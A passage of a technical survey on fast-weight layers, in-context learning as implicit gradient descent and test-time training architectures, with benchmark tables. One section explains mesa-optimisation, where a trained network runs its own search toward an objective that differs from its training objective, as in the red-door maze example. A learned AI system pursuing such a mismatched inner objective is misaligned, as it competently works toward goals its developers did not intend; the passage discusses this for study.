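The remaining attention layers still slow down as a text grows, and they now account for most of the added compute. The Qwen team converted these layers to sparse attention late in training (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026). Each layer scores the text in blocks of four tokens, using a compressed key for each block, and then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 512 highest-scoring blocks, so it never attends to more than 2,051 tokens at once. But it still stores all the keys and values, and with a million tokens it has to score 250,000 blocks for every new token.

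## Gradient descent inside a transformer's forward pass

In the DeltaNet and its relatives, researchers chose the update rule, and training determined what the network wrote to its fast weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that training can also produce a learning algorithm that nobody built in. When they gave small linear attention networks a series of example pairs, the networks computed fast weights that amounted to a step of gradient descent on those examples, even though the slow weights were frozen. This might explain in-context learning in language models, but the evidence for models trained on ordinary text is much weaker.

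### One gradient step from one layer

The task is linear regression. A hidden matrix, different for each task, turns inputs x into outputs y. The network receives N example pairs and one further input, and has to predict its output. A conventional learner would start from a guess W₀ and take a gradient step on the mean squared error:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate. Each term in the sum is the outer product of a prediction error and an input. Linear attention adds up outer products of values and keys, so it computes the same sum if every key is an input and every value is a prediction error.

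Suitable slow weights can make the layer perform one step of gradient descent. Each token contains an input xᵢ and its output yᵢ side by side. The key and query matrices copy the input and ignore the output. The value matrix, which contains the guess W₀, computes the error W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ, and a final matrix multiplies the result by η/N. The token for the new input x has −W₀ x in place of the unknown output. The layer adds its result to this entry, and reversing the sign gives (W₀ + ΔW) x, the prediction after the gradient step.

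Suppose the examples are x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, the new input is 3, W₀ is 1 and η is 0.2. The correct answer is 6, but W₀ gives 3.

| Example | Key | Value (prediction error) | Value × key |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | −4 |

The products add up to −5, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −0.5. The new token starts at −3, and the layer adds −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 to give −4.5. Changing the sign gives a prediction of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would move the weight from 1 to 1.5 and also predict 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

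The layer applies the same update to the examples, whose outputs fall from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. A second identical layer therefore starts with errors half as large and moves the prediction to 5.25, just as a second gradient step would. A stack of K layers can perform K steps of gradient descent.

If W₀ is zero, each value is −yᵢ, and the sum is the outer product memory of 1972 with its sign reversed. One gradient step from zero is therefore the same computation as one pass of Hebbian storage.

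### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer instead of setting its weights by hand. Each task had ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output number, and the layer never saw the same task twice. For comparison, they took one gradient step from weights of zero, with a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks.

The two methods made almost identical predictions on 10,000 further tasks. After a correction for scale, the trained weight matrices visibly matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. The errors of both methods also rose quickly when the inputs were larger than in training.

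Because the comparison started from zero, these results show equally well that the layer had become a Hebbian memory with a well-chosen scale. Deeper networks are a better test, since a second gradient step requires new errors. Trained networks with two and five layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant called GD++ matched them almost perfectly. Before each step it also replaces every input x with

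(I − γ X Xᵀ) x

where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. For the five-layer network, GD++ needed ten tuned numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The match there was in behaviour, since averaging the weights with the construction now increased the error.

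These experiments trained the networks directly on regression, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modeling by training networks to predict the next observation from simulated systems that change over time. Each observation and the next one can serve as an example pair. A single linear layer again learned to take one gradient step, this time from a learned starting guess, which makes it an in-context version of MAML.

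The same study also tested standard transformers with seven softmax layers. Their error was close to that of seven steps of a more elaborate gradient method, whose settings the researchers had chosen for accuracy, not resemblance to the network. The first layer joined neighbouring observations into pairs, and the later layers improved the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues described the parameters of the inner model as an implicit type of fast weights.

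### Solving the inner problem completely

If each layer takes only one step, a network needs many layers to fit its examples well. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a layer that finds the best fast weights at every token, i.e. those with the smallest squared error over all the keys and values so far. It keeps two matrices:

G ← λG + β v kᵀ

H ← λH + β k kᵀ

and reads them with

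y = G (H + R)⁻¹ q

Here λ is a decay factor, β is the write strength, and R is a fixed matrix that penalizes very large weights. G is an ordinary decaying memory. H records how the keys overlap, and its inverse removes the resulting interference.

In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, G is (5, 4), which on its own returns 5 instead of 2 for the first key. Without decay or R, the inverse of H changes the query (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), and G then returns 5 − 3 = 2. The same calculation returns exactly 5 for the second key, without the repetition that the DeltaNet needs.

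The layer uses the conjugate gradient method instead of computing the inverse directly. This method approaches the solution in steps, normally 30. With 30 steps, the layer performs roughly 30 times as many arithmetic operations as a Mamba-2 layer. Letting each calculation stop once it was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps without making predictions worse. Training speed remained competitive because the layer processes tokens in chunks. An earlier version from 2023, which had to process one token at a time, was about ten times slower with 400 million parameters.

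Von Oswald and colleagues compared models with a billion parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The first column covers reasoning tests on which seeing more of the text helps.

| Model | Reasoning | Recall from the text | Unscrambling words after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
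| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet's gain over the Gated DeltaNet is small for so much extra computation. Its average perplexity over six text collections was 13.79, compared with 13.87 for the Gated DeltaNet. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer for more than the first 512 tokens of a text, but worse after that. The gap in recall remains, as expected with a fixed-size memory.

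### Mesa-optimisation

The layer and the 2023 paper take their names from "mesa-optimisation", a term coined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. They call gradient descent the base optimiser when it trains a network. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta").

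Hubinger and colleagues worried that the inner objective might differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would navigate competently to the wrong place.

Von Oswald and colleagues use the word to emphasise that the inner algorithm came from training rather than design. Their case fits the definition reasonably well, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers that search through possible weights. But the inner objective is only the squared error of a small model on the examples in the current input, and the search ends after a fixed number of layers. The network takes no actions and makes no plans. When its inputs are too large, it becomes inaccurate rather than competently optimising a different objective.

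The next-token networks' training objective was mildly mismatched with regression. When von Oswald and colleagues gave these networks regression examples, their predictions got worse at first, then generally improved with more examples. The networks had learned to treat every two neighbouring tokens as a pair, so they also used each output to predict the unrelated input that followed it, which had been correct on the training sequences.

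MesaNet differs because its designers built the optimiser into the layer. Training determines only the keys and values, which define the regression problem the layer solves.

### What training finds in general

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that researchers were confusing the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent with the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. They pointed out that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of Meta's language model LLaMa-7B, whose real matrices are far less sparse. The sparsity argument is weak, because only the product of the two matrices matters and many pairs of less sparse matrices have the same product.

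Training finds such weights for small linear models, at least under some conditions. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single layer takes one gradient step with rescaled directions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that next-token training leads to one plain gradient step if the data meet a certain condition, but generally not otherwise.

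Even on regression, "gradient descent" may be too narrow a description of what deep transformers do. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compared successive layers with steps of known methods, including a form of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. The number of Newton steps needed to match a layer grew linearly with the layer's depth, while the number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially. GD++ was an earlier sign of this, since it also corrects for curvature.

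The correspondence extends beyond linear attention. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained single layers to classify points from labelled examples. The softmax layer behaved like a gradient step on a model that compares inputs by distance. The step size was smaller when many examples lay close to the query.

### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B up to eight examples of a task in its prompt, and separately trained copies of it on the same examples by gradient descent. The prompted and trained models assigned high probability to different words, and prompting was usually more accurate. After training on eight examples, the model sorted news articles by topic with 42% accuracy, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. The examples in a prompt may mainly help the model identify a task it has already learned.

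LLaMa's answers also changed when Shen and colleagues shuffled the examples in the prompt, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shuffling changed LLaMa's answers more than it changed the results of gradient descent variants that process examples in sequence. This order dependence rules out an exact batch step, but not every inner learner, since one that gave recent examples more weight would also depend on the order.

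Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models effectively fine-tune themselves on their prompts, and supported this with measures of similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which cannot learn in context. The trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five datasets on a corrected measure of how attention outputs change, where 1 means identical directions. The trained model scored clearly higher on three of the five datasets on a second measure, which compares attention patterns.

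Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that each layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning changes a layer according to errors passed back from later ones. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow resembled in-context learning more closely, but the average similarity on the first measure was still only 0.17.

Both studies tested changes to the language model's own weights. In the 2022 construction, the inner model is instead a small regression model that exists only in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by training only one layer's value matrix, but acknowledged that they could not search every possible inner model. Their results are therefore strong evidence against self-fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against some smaller inner learner.

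### Context as an implied weight change

A more recent argument starts from an exact identity. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) consider an attention layer followed by a layer with weights W. For a given token, let the attention output be a without the context and a′ with it. Then

ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / (a · a)

is the smallest change to W that makes the layer respond to a exactly as it would have responded to a′. It is a delta rule write with a as the key. The model never carries it out, but the output is the same as if it had.

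The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that a model learns. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that any series of added weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent on some objective. Their experiments, which cover only linear regression, are more informative. In a trained transformer, the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

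*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the identity to the Gemma and Llama architectures. The implied parameter change still differs for every token, so unlike in a DeltaNet, no single fast weight matrix stores the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves it to later work to study such changes in models trained on language.

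Work from 2026 has added more constructions than evidence about language models. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the correspondence to prompts that contain scored answers, but the extended correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear attention network that returns the least-squares answer, but notes that it is unclear whether training finds such algorithms.

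*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the question as unsettled even for regression, and cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with a patchwork of memorised shortcuts instead of one general method. Another possible mechanism is a set of attention heads that identify the task from the examples and pass it on as a vector. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger language models rely mainly on these heads when learning from a few examples. Such a model could select a skill it learned in training without fitting a new one to the prompt.

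## Test-time training layers

Test-time training updates a model's weights with ordinary gradient steps on the text or image the model is processing. It arose separately from fast weights, as researchers tried to adapt language models to the text in front of them and to help image classifiers handle pictures unlike those in their training set. In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues turned the idea into a layer for language models. Linear attention and the DeltaNet are two of the layer's simplest cases.

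### Dynamic evaluation

A name that occurs once in an article will probably occur again, but a language model with fixed weights can use the first occurrence only through its activations. In 2010 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed continuing to train the model on the test text, with a gradient step after every word. In this method, called dynamic evaluation, the model predicts each word before training on it, so the answers do not leak.

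Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, studied the method in detail. They split the text into segments of five words, or 20 characters for models that predict single characters. The model predicts a segment with its current weights θ, computes the gradient of its error L, and changes the weights before the next segment:

θ ← θ − η ∇L + λ (θ₀ − θ)

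Here θ₀ stands for the weights from training, and the last term pulls the model back towards them. If f is the difference θ − θ₀, the same rule reads

f ← (1 − λ) f − η ∇L

This is almost exactly Hinton and Plaut's rule for fast weights, with the slow weights frozen. (Krause and colleagues also scaled each step by the typical size of that weight's gradient during training.)

Dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of a strong LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1 on the Penn Treebank and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2. The gain on WikiText-2 is larger, probably because that dataset keeps whole articles in order, so there is more to adapt to. A neural cache, which stores past hidden states with the words that followed them, had reached 52.8 on the Penn Treebank and 52.0 on WikiText-2 with the same type of network.

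Every text needs its own copy of the weights, so processing many texts at once takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, Krause and colleagues tried a version that keeps the trained weights fixed and adapts only a matrix of 250,000 numbers, which starts at zero and acts on part of the hidden state. On Wikipedia text, this version reached 1.13 bits per character, compared with 1.24 for the fixed model and 1.08 for full dynamic evaluation, or about two thirds of the full gain. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) later applied the segment-by-segment method to Transformer-XL.

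Ordinary training does not prepare a model for such updates. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu, Hinton and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with Fast Weight Layers, which express the gradient updates as linear attention. The layers also run during training, so training adapts the slow weights to use the updates well. They need little extra computation, whereas Clark and colleagues estimated that dynamic evaluation takes more than three times as much computation as normal use.

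### Training on a test image

The name "test-time training" comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), Sun, Wang and colleagues wanted a classifier to adapt to images that differ from its training set, for example because of fog or camera noise. A test image has no label, so they needed a task whose answers they could generate themselves. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle.

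The lower layers of their network feed two branches, one that predicts the object and one that predicts its rotation angle. Normal training adjusts the whole network on both tasks. For each test image, the system takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and changes only the shared lower layers. It then predicts the object and discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes from one image to the next.

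On video frames showing seven kinds of object, a conventional network reached 41.4% accuracy. Training on both tasks without adapting to the test images gave 42.4%, while test-time training gave 45.2% and its online version 45.4%. The online version gained much more when a long stream of images had the same kind of corruption. It made fewer errors than a competing method on 13 of 15 kinds of corruption, although that method had trained on the entire unlabelled test set in advance.

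A step on the rotation task reduces the recognition error only if the gradients of the two tasks point in similar directions. The same condition determined whether retraining on one pair of patterns helped another pair in Hinton and Plaut's network. Researchers had chosen the rotation task by hand, and its effect varied by object. Adapting the network raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes, for which the rotation task is less meaningful.

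### A layer that trains a small model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, moved the procedure inside a layer and let training choose the task. The layer's memory is a small model f with fast weights W, and the layer stores tokens by training f on them. Slow matrices turn each token x into a key k, a value v and a query q, as in attention. The inner loss measures how far f is from returning the value when given the key:

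ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The layer takes one gradient step on this loss and then applies the updated model to the query:

W ← W − η ∇ℓ(W; x)

y = f(q; W)

Sun and colleagues call the task reconstruction because the key and value are partial views of the same token, and f is trained to recover the value from the key.

If f is just a matrix, then f(k; W) = W k and the gradient is 2 (W k − v) kᵀ. Training on one token at a time gives

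W ← W + 2η (v − W k) kᵀ

which is the delta rule with β = 2η. Now suppose that W starts at zero and the layer computes the gradients of all tokens at that starting point, as a single batch. W k is then zero for every token, each gradient is −2 v kᵀ, and with η = ½ the result is

W = Σ v kᵀ

which is linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues had used the same identity to find a gradient step in a trained attention layer, whereas Sun and colleagues used it to design new layers.

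Their framework also includes softmax attention, if the learner stores every example and predicts a weighted average of the stored values. But its main use is to allow a nonlinear f. A matrix that returns 1 for each of the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) has to return 2 for (1, 1), whereas a two-layer network can learn to return 0. Sun and colleagues tested a linear version, TTT-Linear, and a version with a two-layer network, TTT-MLP.

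Training on one token at a time is slow, and the exact shortcut for the DeltaNet requires a linear memory. Sun and colleagues compromised with batches of 16 tokens, computing all the gradients in a batch with the weights from the end of the previous one. In a model with 125 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, replacing one large batch with batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other change they made. They also rearranged the calculation within each batch into large matrix products, which made training more than five times as fast.

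### What the outer loop learns

The inner loop changes only W, which is reset to its initial value for each new text. The outer loop is ordinary training on next-token prediction. It has to backpropagate through the inner gradient steps, which means computing gradients of gradients.

The outer loop learns the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and so learns the task that a person had to design in 2019. It also learns the rest of the network, a vector that sets the learning rate for each token, and, as in MAML, the starting weights of f. Learning the starting weights did not improve perplexity by itself (it went from 15.23 to 15.27), but the later versions would not train stably without it.

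Earlier meta-learning methods needed a large collection of separate tasks, but test-time training layers can be trained on any collection of texts, because each text is a training set for the inner loop. Sun and colleagues accept that a network with such layers is a special case of a fast weight programmer, where W is the fast weights and the outer-loop parameters are the slow weights. In their view, test-time training adds an explicit learning problem, and each update is a step towards solving it.

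They compared both versions with a Transformer and with Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the Transformer did about equally well for the same amount of computation. With 8,000 tokens, both versions beat Mamba. On books, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after 16,000 tokens, while both versions kept improving up to 32,000. For the same amount of computation, the version with the two-layer memory did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts but better in long ones.

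TTT-Linear took 0.27 seconds per training step at 2,000 tokens, slightly less than the Transformer's 0.30 on the same hardware. TTT-MLP was much slower than expected from its number of arithmetic operations, because it has to move its larger fast weights in and out of the processor's memory. Sun and colleagues did not settle whether the benefits of a nonlinear memory would ever outweigh this slowdown.

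### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the reconstruction loss and changed the optimiser. In the notation used here, their update is

S ← μS − η ∇ℓ(W; x)

W ← λW + S

The factor λ makes old memories fade, as in the palimpsest networks of 1986. S is momentum, a running total of recent gradient steps. Slow weights compute μ, η and λ from each token, so the memory can drop its momentum when the subject changes.

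Behrouz and colleagues describe the gradient as a measure of surprise, since it is large when the memory returns the wrong value. They introduced momentum because a surprising moment can be followed by important tokens that are not surprising in themselves. In the equations, however, momentum finishes storing the surprising token and does not store any more of the tokens that follow. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with μ = 0.5, η = 0.25 and no forgetting, and the text stores the value 2 under the key 1. The gradient is −4, so S is 1 and W rises to 1. If the tokens after that have unrelated keys, and hence no gradient here, S shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25, while W rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2.

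The memory is a network with one or more layers. Deeper versions predicted text better at every length tested, but training slowed in proportion to the depth. Titans can combine this memory with attention. In one variant, the model cuts the text into segments, uses each segment to query the memory, and puts the retrieved information in front of the segment as extra tokens. Attention then processes the combined sequence, and its output goes into the memory.

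Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters. At that size, the memory without attention had a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.2 for the Gated DeltaNet, 24.2 for the TTT layer of 2024 and 25.2 for a Transformer. It averaged 51.5% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 49.6% for the Gated DeltaNet and 48.6% for the Transformer. The paper reports an average of 47.3% for the TTT layer, but the eight scores it lists for that layer average 49.4%.

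The differences were much larger for exact recall. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each model found a single planted item, on the easiest and the hardest of three tests.

| Model | Easiest, 16,000 tokens | Hardest, 2,000 tokens | Hardest, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer of 2024 | 88.4 | 78.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 5.4 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2 | 90.4 | 80.6 |
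| Titans, memory and attention | 98.4 | 98.2 | 95.2 |

The TTT layer of 2024 has no forgetting mechanism, which may explain why it failed on long texts. Removing parts of Titans also hurt performance, though less severely. On another long-context test, its memory scored 92.7%, which fell to 87.1% without momentum, 85.6% without forgetting and 85.3% with a matrix in place of the deeper network.

Behrouz and colleagues also report that a small Titans model outperformed GPT-4 on a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through very long documents. They had fine-tuned the Titans model for that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of its general ability.

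*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the Titans results were hard to reproduce because the code was missing and several design choices were under-specified. It offers a simplified reimplementation that tests those choices.

### Larger chunks

Batches of 16 tokens are too small to keep a graphics processor busy, particularly if the memory is a large network. *Test-Time Training Done Right*, by Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents LaCT, which updates a nonlinear memory in large chunks instead. According to Kim and Kothari's *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), the public LaCT model with 760 million parameters uses chunks of 2,048 tokens. A text of 16,384 tokens then needs 8 updates, compared with 1,024 for batches of 16.

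LaCT's fast weights contain nothing from the current chunk until it ends, so LaCT adds attention over the nearby text. Large batches had clearly hurt the 2024 models, but those models had no such attention.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in this LaCT model and in a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. LaCT found a single planted item in 95.8% of texts of 16,000 tokens, and the DeltaNet found it in all of them. When the text also contained similar items under other keys, LaCT's accuracy was 70.2% at 4,000 tokens and 24.2% at 16,000, compared with 23.6% and 3.4% for the DeltaNet. The two models also differ in size and training, so the nonlinear memory may not be the reason for LaCT's lead on the second test.

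### Next-token prediction in the inner loop

In all these layers, the inner loop learns to reconstruct values, although the purpose of the whole model is to predict text. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) used next-token prediction for the inner loop as well, and trained the model end to end for it. This amounts to dynamic evaluation of a model trained for the updates. However, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, point out that full gradient steps on each prompt take a lot of computation in a large model, are hard to run in parallel, and change much of the network.

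### Fast weights in existing models

Most of these designs require training a new model. Feng and colleagues (2026) proposed In-Place TTT, which turns part of an existing transformer into fast weights. Each of the transformer's feedforward layers computes a list of activities z from its input and multiplies it by a final matrix, W_down. In-Place TTT starts from the trained W_down and, after each chunk of text, adds

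W_down ← W_down + η Σ v zᵀ

with the sum over the tokens in the chunk. Here z is the key. The value v comes from the embeddings of nearby tokens, through a short filter and a trained matrix. It can, for example, represent the next token, so that the memory links a state of the network to the word that followed it.

The inner loss behind this rule is −v · (W_down z), which falls as the output moves further in the direction of v, with no penalty for overshooting. The update is therefore Hebbian. As in Hinton and Plaut's network, the temporary change adds to a slow weight on the same connection.

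Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Select-TTT* that In-Place TTT did well on synthetic retrieval tests but helped little on more realistic questions. They tested it on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each, and on LoCoMo, which has about 1,980 questions about long conversations. The table gives scores in percent, including those of their own method.

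| Model | Test | Released model | In-Place TTT | Select-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval-S | 33.4 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongMemEval-S | 27.2 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoCoMo | 39.6 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | LoCoMo | 25.2 | 25.5 | 26.2 |

Llama's 0.2-point gain on LongMemEval-S amounts to one more correct answer. These models also keep full attention over the whole conversation, so the fast weights only supplement it.

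### Which parts of a text to store

Wu and colleagues suspected that In-Place TTT stores too much irrelevant text. LongMemEval-S records which chat session contains each answer, so they could vary the write strength of relevant and irrelevant chunks separately. Strengthening the writes for relevant chunks raised Llama's accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while strengthening them for irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

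Outside an experiment, nobody marks the relevant chunks in advance. Select-TTT estimates relevance from the model's own predictions. It takes the hidden states of a chunk, checks how much probability they assign to the words of the user's question, and averages over the best tenth of positions. A low score s means high relevance. For T chunks, chunk i gets the multiplier

λᵢ = T exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−sⱼ/τ)

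with τ = 0.1 and an upper limit of 10. With three chunks that score 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the multipliers are about 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They average 1, so the total amount of writing stays the same unless a multiplier reaches the limit.

The estimate is rough. The top-ranked chunk of 2,048 tokens contained the answer in only 20% of cases, and at least one of the top five chunks contained it in 58%. This was still better than two standard similarity measures. Select-TTT helped Llama most with questions that require combining evidence from several places, but accuracy fell from 58.6% to 54.3% on questions about facts the user had stated in a single session.

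Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further on long documents with questions. Select-TTT scored 37.4% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 35.6% for In-Place TTT and 35.0% for the same training without fast weights. Select-TTT's scoring step adds little computation, but it needs the question before the model writes to its memory, so the model would have to write the memory again for a new question about the same history.

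### The next hidden state as the value

In TTT-NTP, Ouyang and colleagues changed what the fast weights store. The value for each position is the hidden state that the same layer computes at the next position, multiplied by a trained matrix. Because the model computes this state from the text so far, the state carries more information than the next word alone.

They also write differently once training is over. The model reads the whole prompt first. The method then takes the keys X and target values Y from at most the last 8,192 tokens and calculates one change to the matrix:

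ΔW = (Y − W X) Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

ΔW is the change that brings W closest to returning every target, with a penalty on large changes. The inverse removes interference between overlapping keys, as it does in MesaNet. The method adds a scaled ΔW to W before the model answers and restores the original W afterwards.

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of each of four models on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last three versions of each model had the same further training on long documents.

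| Model | Released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT scored below the released model in all four cases, despite its earlier success on the same tests. In the three larger models, most of the drop came from the further training, which lowered scores even without fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues also built the values for their In-Place version from hidden states, whereas Wu and colleagues describe them as coming from token embeddings. The result suggests that the method depends heavily on its training and implementation details, but it does not clearly show that the earlier success fails to replicate.

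TTT-NTP differs from In-Place TTT in both the stored value and the final calculation. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, Ouyang and colleagues varied only the stored value. The next hidden state scored about five points higher than each of three mixtures of neighbouring states at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and nine points higher at 16,000. The calculation matters more. Replacing it with a plain sum of outer products lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 71.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 59.7% to 12.6% for Llama.

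The advantage was smaller on real documents. On 215 multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, but further training alone raised it to 29.3%, which is four fewer correct answers. Scores on general knowledge and common sense changed by at most one point on average.

### Training a memory for later use

Two other projects from 2026 kept the update rule and changed the outer loop. Next-token prediction trains a model to predict the next word, which often depends only on the last few words. It therefore does little to train the slow weights to preserve a fact that will matter thousands of tokens later.

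Hwang and colleagues proposed ReFINE, a method that rewards a model for good predictions several tokens long. It divides a text into chunks and picks a position in each, favouring places where the model is uncertain. The model then writes a few tokens from that position; five worked best. The reward is the similarity between the model's hidden states for its continuation and those for the real one, so a paraphrase can score well. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely, while ordinary next-token training continues.

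They compared this with the same amount of ordinary training, on 200 million tokens. Average scores on 12 long-context tasks rose as follows.

| Model | Original | Ordinary training | ReFINE | ReFINE, also on the test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 13.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 14.2 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 17.9 |

The paper's headline gains over ordinary training are 25% and 8% in relative terms, or 3.4 and 1.3 points in absolute terms, from a low base. The last column adds a second kind of test-time training, in which the model trains on the prompt with the same reinforcement learning before it answers. This requires generating text and computing gradients for every prompt, so it loses some of the speed that makes fast weights attractive.

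Kim and Kothari instead trained the model with questions about text generated from simulated worlds. For example, someone puts a key in the pantry and later moves it to the bedroom. After at least 4,096 further tokens and 16 other changes to the world, they asked the model where the key was. They ran the question on a temporary copy of the model's state and then discarded the copy, so the answer never entered the main text. The correct answer is the latest location, so the slow weights have to learn both to keep facts and to replace them.

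The table compares this with training on the same events without questions. It shows percent accuracy on BABILong, which hides simple stories in long texts, and on a task that requires finding a single planted item.

| Model | BABILong, events only | BABILong, with questions | Single item, events only | Single item, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 25.6 | 31.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
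| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 21.2 | 22.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.6 | 27.2 | 68.8 | 75.8 |

RWKV-7 was trained differently and tested on longer texts, so its scores are not comparable with the others. Each result comes from a single training run, and the DeltaNet's gain on BABILong is small enough that it could be due to the choice of test questions. It is also unclear whether the delay matters, because Kim and Kothari did not include immediate questions in this comparison and describe their other experiments on timing as mixed. Practice with questions also teaches a model to answer briefly and stop, which could raise its scores without improving its memory.

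Exact recall of several items remained poor under both methods. ReFINE raised the DeltaNet's accuracy among competing keys at 16,000 tokens from 3.4% to 8.8%, while ordinary training raised it to 7.8%. In Kim and Kothari's tests, the delayed questions lowered its accuracy from 20.0% to 14.5% at retrieving several values from a 4,000-token text.

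## Whether fast weights can hold lasting knowledge

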